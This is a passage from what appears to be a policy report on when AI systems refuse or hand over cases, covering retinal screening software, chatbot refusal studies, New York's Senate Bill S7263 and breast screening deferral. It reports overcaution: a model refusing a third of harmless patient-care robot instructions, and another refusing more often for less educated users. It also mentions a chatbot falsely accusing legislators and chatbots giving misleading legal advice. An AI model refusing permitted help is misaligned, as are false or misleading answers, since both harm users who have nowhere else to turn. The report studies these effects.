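Recent studies report much lower rejection rates, but a low rate can also be a problem. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, software used at a health centre in Moga, India, accepted the images of 682 of 686 eyes (99.4%). Human graders judged 50 of the 686 impossible to assess, and 21 of those had cataracts, which cloud the lens. The software rejected none of the eyes with cataracts. A rejection could have helped those patients, because they needed to see an eye doctor anyway.

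People and software can also disagree about which images are too poor to grade. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, started with 254 eyes. The software could not grade four of them and the human graders could not grade five, but only two eyes were in both groups. So few rejections are weak evidence of how often people and software disagree, but they show that a person can sometimes grade an image that the software cannot.

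Published results often don't show what happens to patients whose images are unusable. In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 31.5% of 7,651 patients needed a referral, but that figure combines eye disease, unusable images and poor eyesight. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found that AI screening made people more likely to attend their next appointment. But the studies it covered lacked data on unusable images, so the review can't show how many of those patients dropped out.

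### Refusals by chatbots

Chatbots now rarely refuse health questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models with open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall and none in English, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. These figures include only explicit refusals with no useful content, not replies that are too vague to help.

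*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other models refused none. Several of Opus 5's refusals were to questions about psychiatric medication or to clinicians asking about patient care. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) checked 1,600 answers about medical evidence, some of it false, and found no refusals, even to potentially dangerous questions.

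Refusals are more common when a model has to act. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models instructions for a robot that looks after patients. On average, they refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. Most models refused less than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Refusing to fetch a patient a glass of water may be a more serious failure than declining a trivia question, because the patient may have nobody else to ask.

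A low average refusal rate can also hide worse treatment of some users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short biographies of imaginary users to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of the questions without a biography, but almost 11% when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker. The reason given was sometimes that the subject was outside the user's experience, although the model answered the same question correctly for other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not show this pattern of refusals. The models are now old and the biographies were exaggerated, but a regulator could repeat the test cheaply on current models.

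Chatbots have become more willing to help with legal questions. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked 23 chatbots questions based on 65 court cases about people who had given legal advice without a licence. American law generally lets anyone explain the law but allows only lawyers to apply it to someone's situation. The chatbots applied the law to the user's situation in 58.4% of replies, and newer models did so more often. The percentage is approximate because a language model labelled the replies and agreed only moderately well with human labellers.

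Company policy may explain part of the change. In its 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before the policy change. The models also differ in other ways, however.

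Many people who use chatbots for legal help have no lawyer to turn to. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. In England, cuts to legal aid have left some areas with no legal aid practice or advice centre. People in these places who are told to consult a lawyer may have to manage alone.

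Escher and colleagues report that the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil cases has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT's release. They also cite research in which people often didn't check a chatbot's legal answer, or checked it by asking another chatbot. This suggests that someone whose chatbot refuses to answer may try a less cautious one, but researchers would need to follow people after a refusal to find out.

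### New York's bill on professional advice

A legislature could go further than setting an abstention threshold and bar chatbots from giving professional advice however confident they are. New York considered this in Senate Bill S7263, sponsored by Senator Gonzalez, one of the legislators whom Meta's chatbot had falsely accused of harassment. The original bill covered law, medicine and many other licensed professions. It would have made a company liable if its chatbot gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be illegal for an unlicensed person to give. Users could have sued for damages even if the company had notified them that they were talking to a machine.

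The law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicted that companies might restrict or abandon chatbots for health and legal information. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and illegal practice began. A company unsure where a court would draw that line would have good reason to refuse even safe questions.

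The New York State Bar Association also supported the bill. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the association's committee on AI agreed that companies should be liable for harm from illegal practice. But it worried that covering so many professions, including interior design, could discourage legitimate uses. It preferred to start where the danger to the public is greatest, and pointed to laws in Nevada, Utah and Illinois that began with mental health.

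Senators narrowed the bill on 26 May 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), would prohibit a company from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. The attorney general would enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The amendment removed a provision that would have let users sue. A companion bill was before the New York State Assembly. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June and lists no floor vote.

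Under the amended wording, a tenant could probably still ask a chatbot how to answer an eviction notice, as long as the chatbot did not pose as a lawyer. That keeps help available to people who can't afford a professional, but doesn't make it more accurate.

### When handing over helps

Supporters of abstention reply that a confident wrong answer harms the same people that a refusal does. Someone without a lawyer has nobody to catch the chatbot's mistakes. Four lawyers reviewed 40 conversations from Escher and colleagues' study and found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. In immigration cases, chatbots failed to ask for essential facts and suggested steps that could draw the attention of officials seeking to deport the user. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, less educated users got more refusals from Claude and also got less accurate answers.

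For those users, a partial answer may be better than either a refusal or a full answer. A chatbot could ask for the missing facts, explain the deadline that applies and name a free legal aid office. Escher and colleagues found that 81% of replies recommended a lawyer or other outside help, but these recommendations became less common after the first exchange.

Breast screening offers better evidence for handing uncertain cases to a person. In a 2022 study, Leibig and colleagues used past German screening scans to test software that decides alone only when it is confident and leaves the rest to a radiologist. On its own, the software was less accurate than the average radiologist. Together, they were more accurate than the radiologist alone. The share of cancers found rose by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared rose by 1 percentage point. The software handled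 63% of the scans. Because the study used past scans, it could not show whether radiologists would read differently if they saw only the difficult ones.

Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of software in routine use in Germany. Among more than 460,000 women, radiologists who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software and still made the final decisions, so the study supports showing them the software's confident judgements more than letting the software decide alone.

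Radiologists in Germany's screening programme already read every scan, so when the software is unsure, one of them can assess the case without the woman having to travel or even know. The Thai clinics had no specialist on site to do this. A legislature could therefore require systems to hand over uncertain cases where a competent fallback already exists, and elsewhere require the deployer to arrange one before it lets a system decline cases.

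### Following the people a system declines

Inspectors can use records of declined cases to detect gaming. The same records could also settle this dispute for a particular use, if the system logged the answer it would have given and a specialist later established the right one. Investigators could then compare the error rates of the system and the fallback on declined cases for each group, and count the people who never reached the fallback.

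If it is unclear whether handing over or flagging is better, a health service could compare them in a randomised trial. Investigators would need about 290 declined cases in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20%. To get a separate result for a group in which the system declines 40% of cases, they would have to screen about 1,500 people from that group.

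If the fallback made fewer errors than the system in every group without long delays, a duty to hand over uncertain cases would be justified for that use. If the fallback was no more accurate but much slower, it would be better for the system to answer and flag its uncertainty. If many people in one group never reached the fallback, the deployer should have to fix that before the system declines any more of their cases.

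Chatbot companies could ask consenting users a few weeks after a refusal whether they had found a professional, asked another chatbot or given up. They could ask users who got an answer the same questions, and have lawyers or doctors assess how each group's problems turned out. If most refused users went on to get competent help, stricter thresholds would do them little harm. If most gave up or followed worse advice from elsewhere, refusals would protect the company more than the user.
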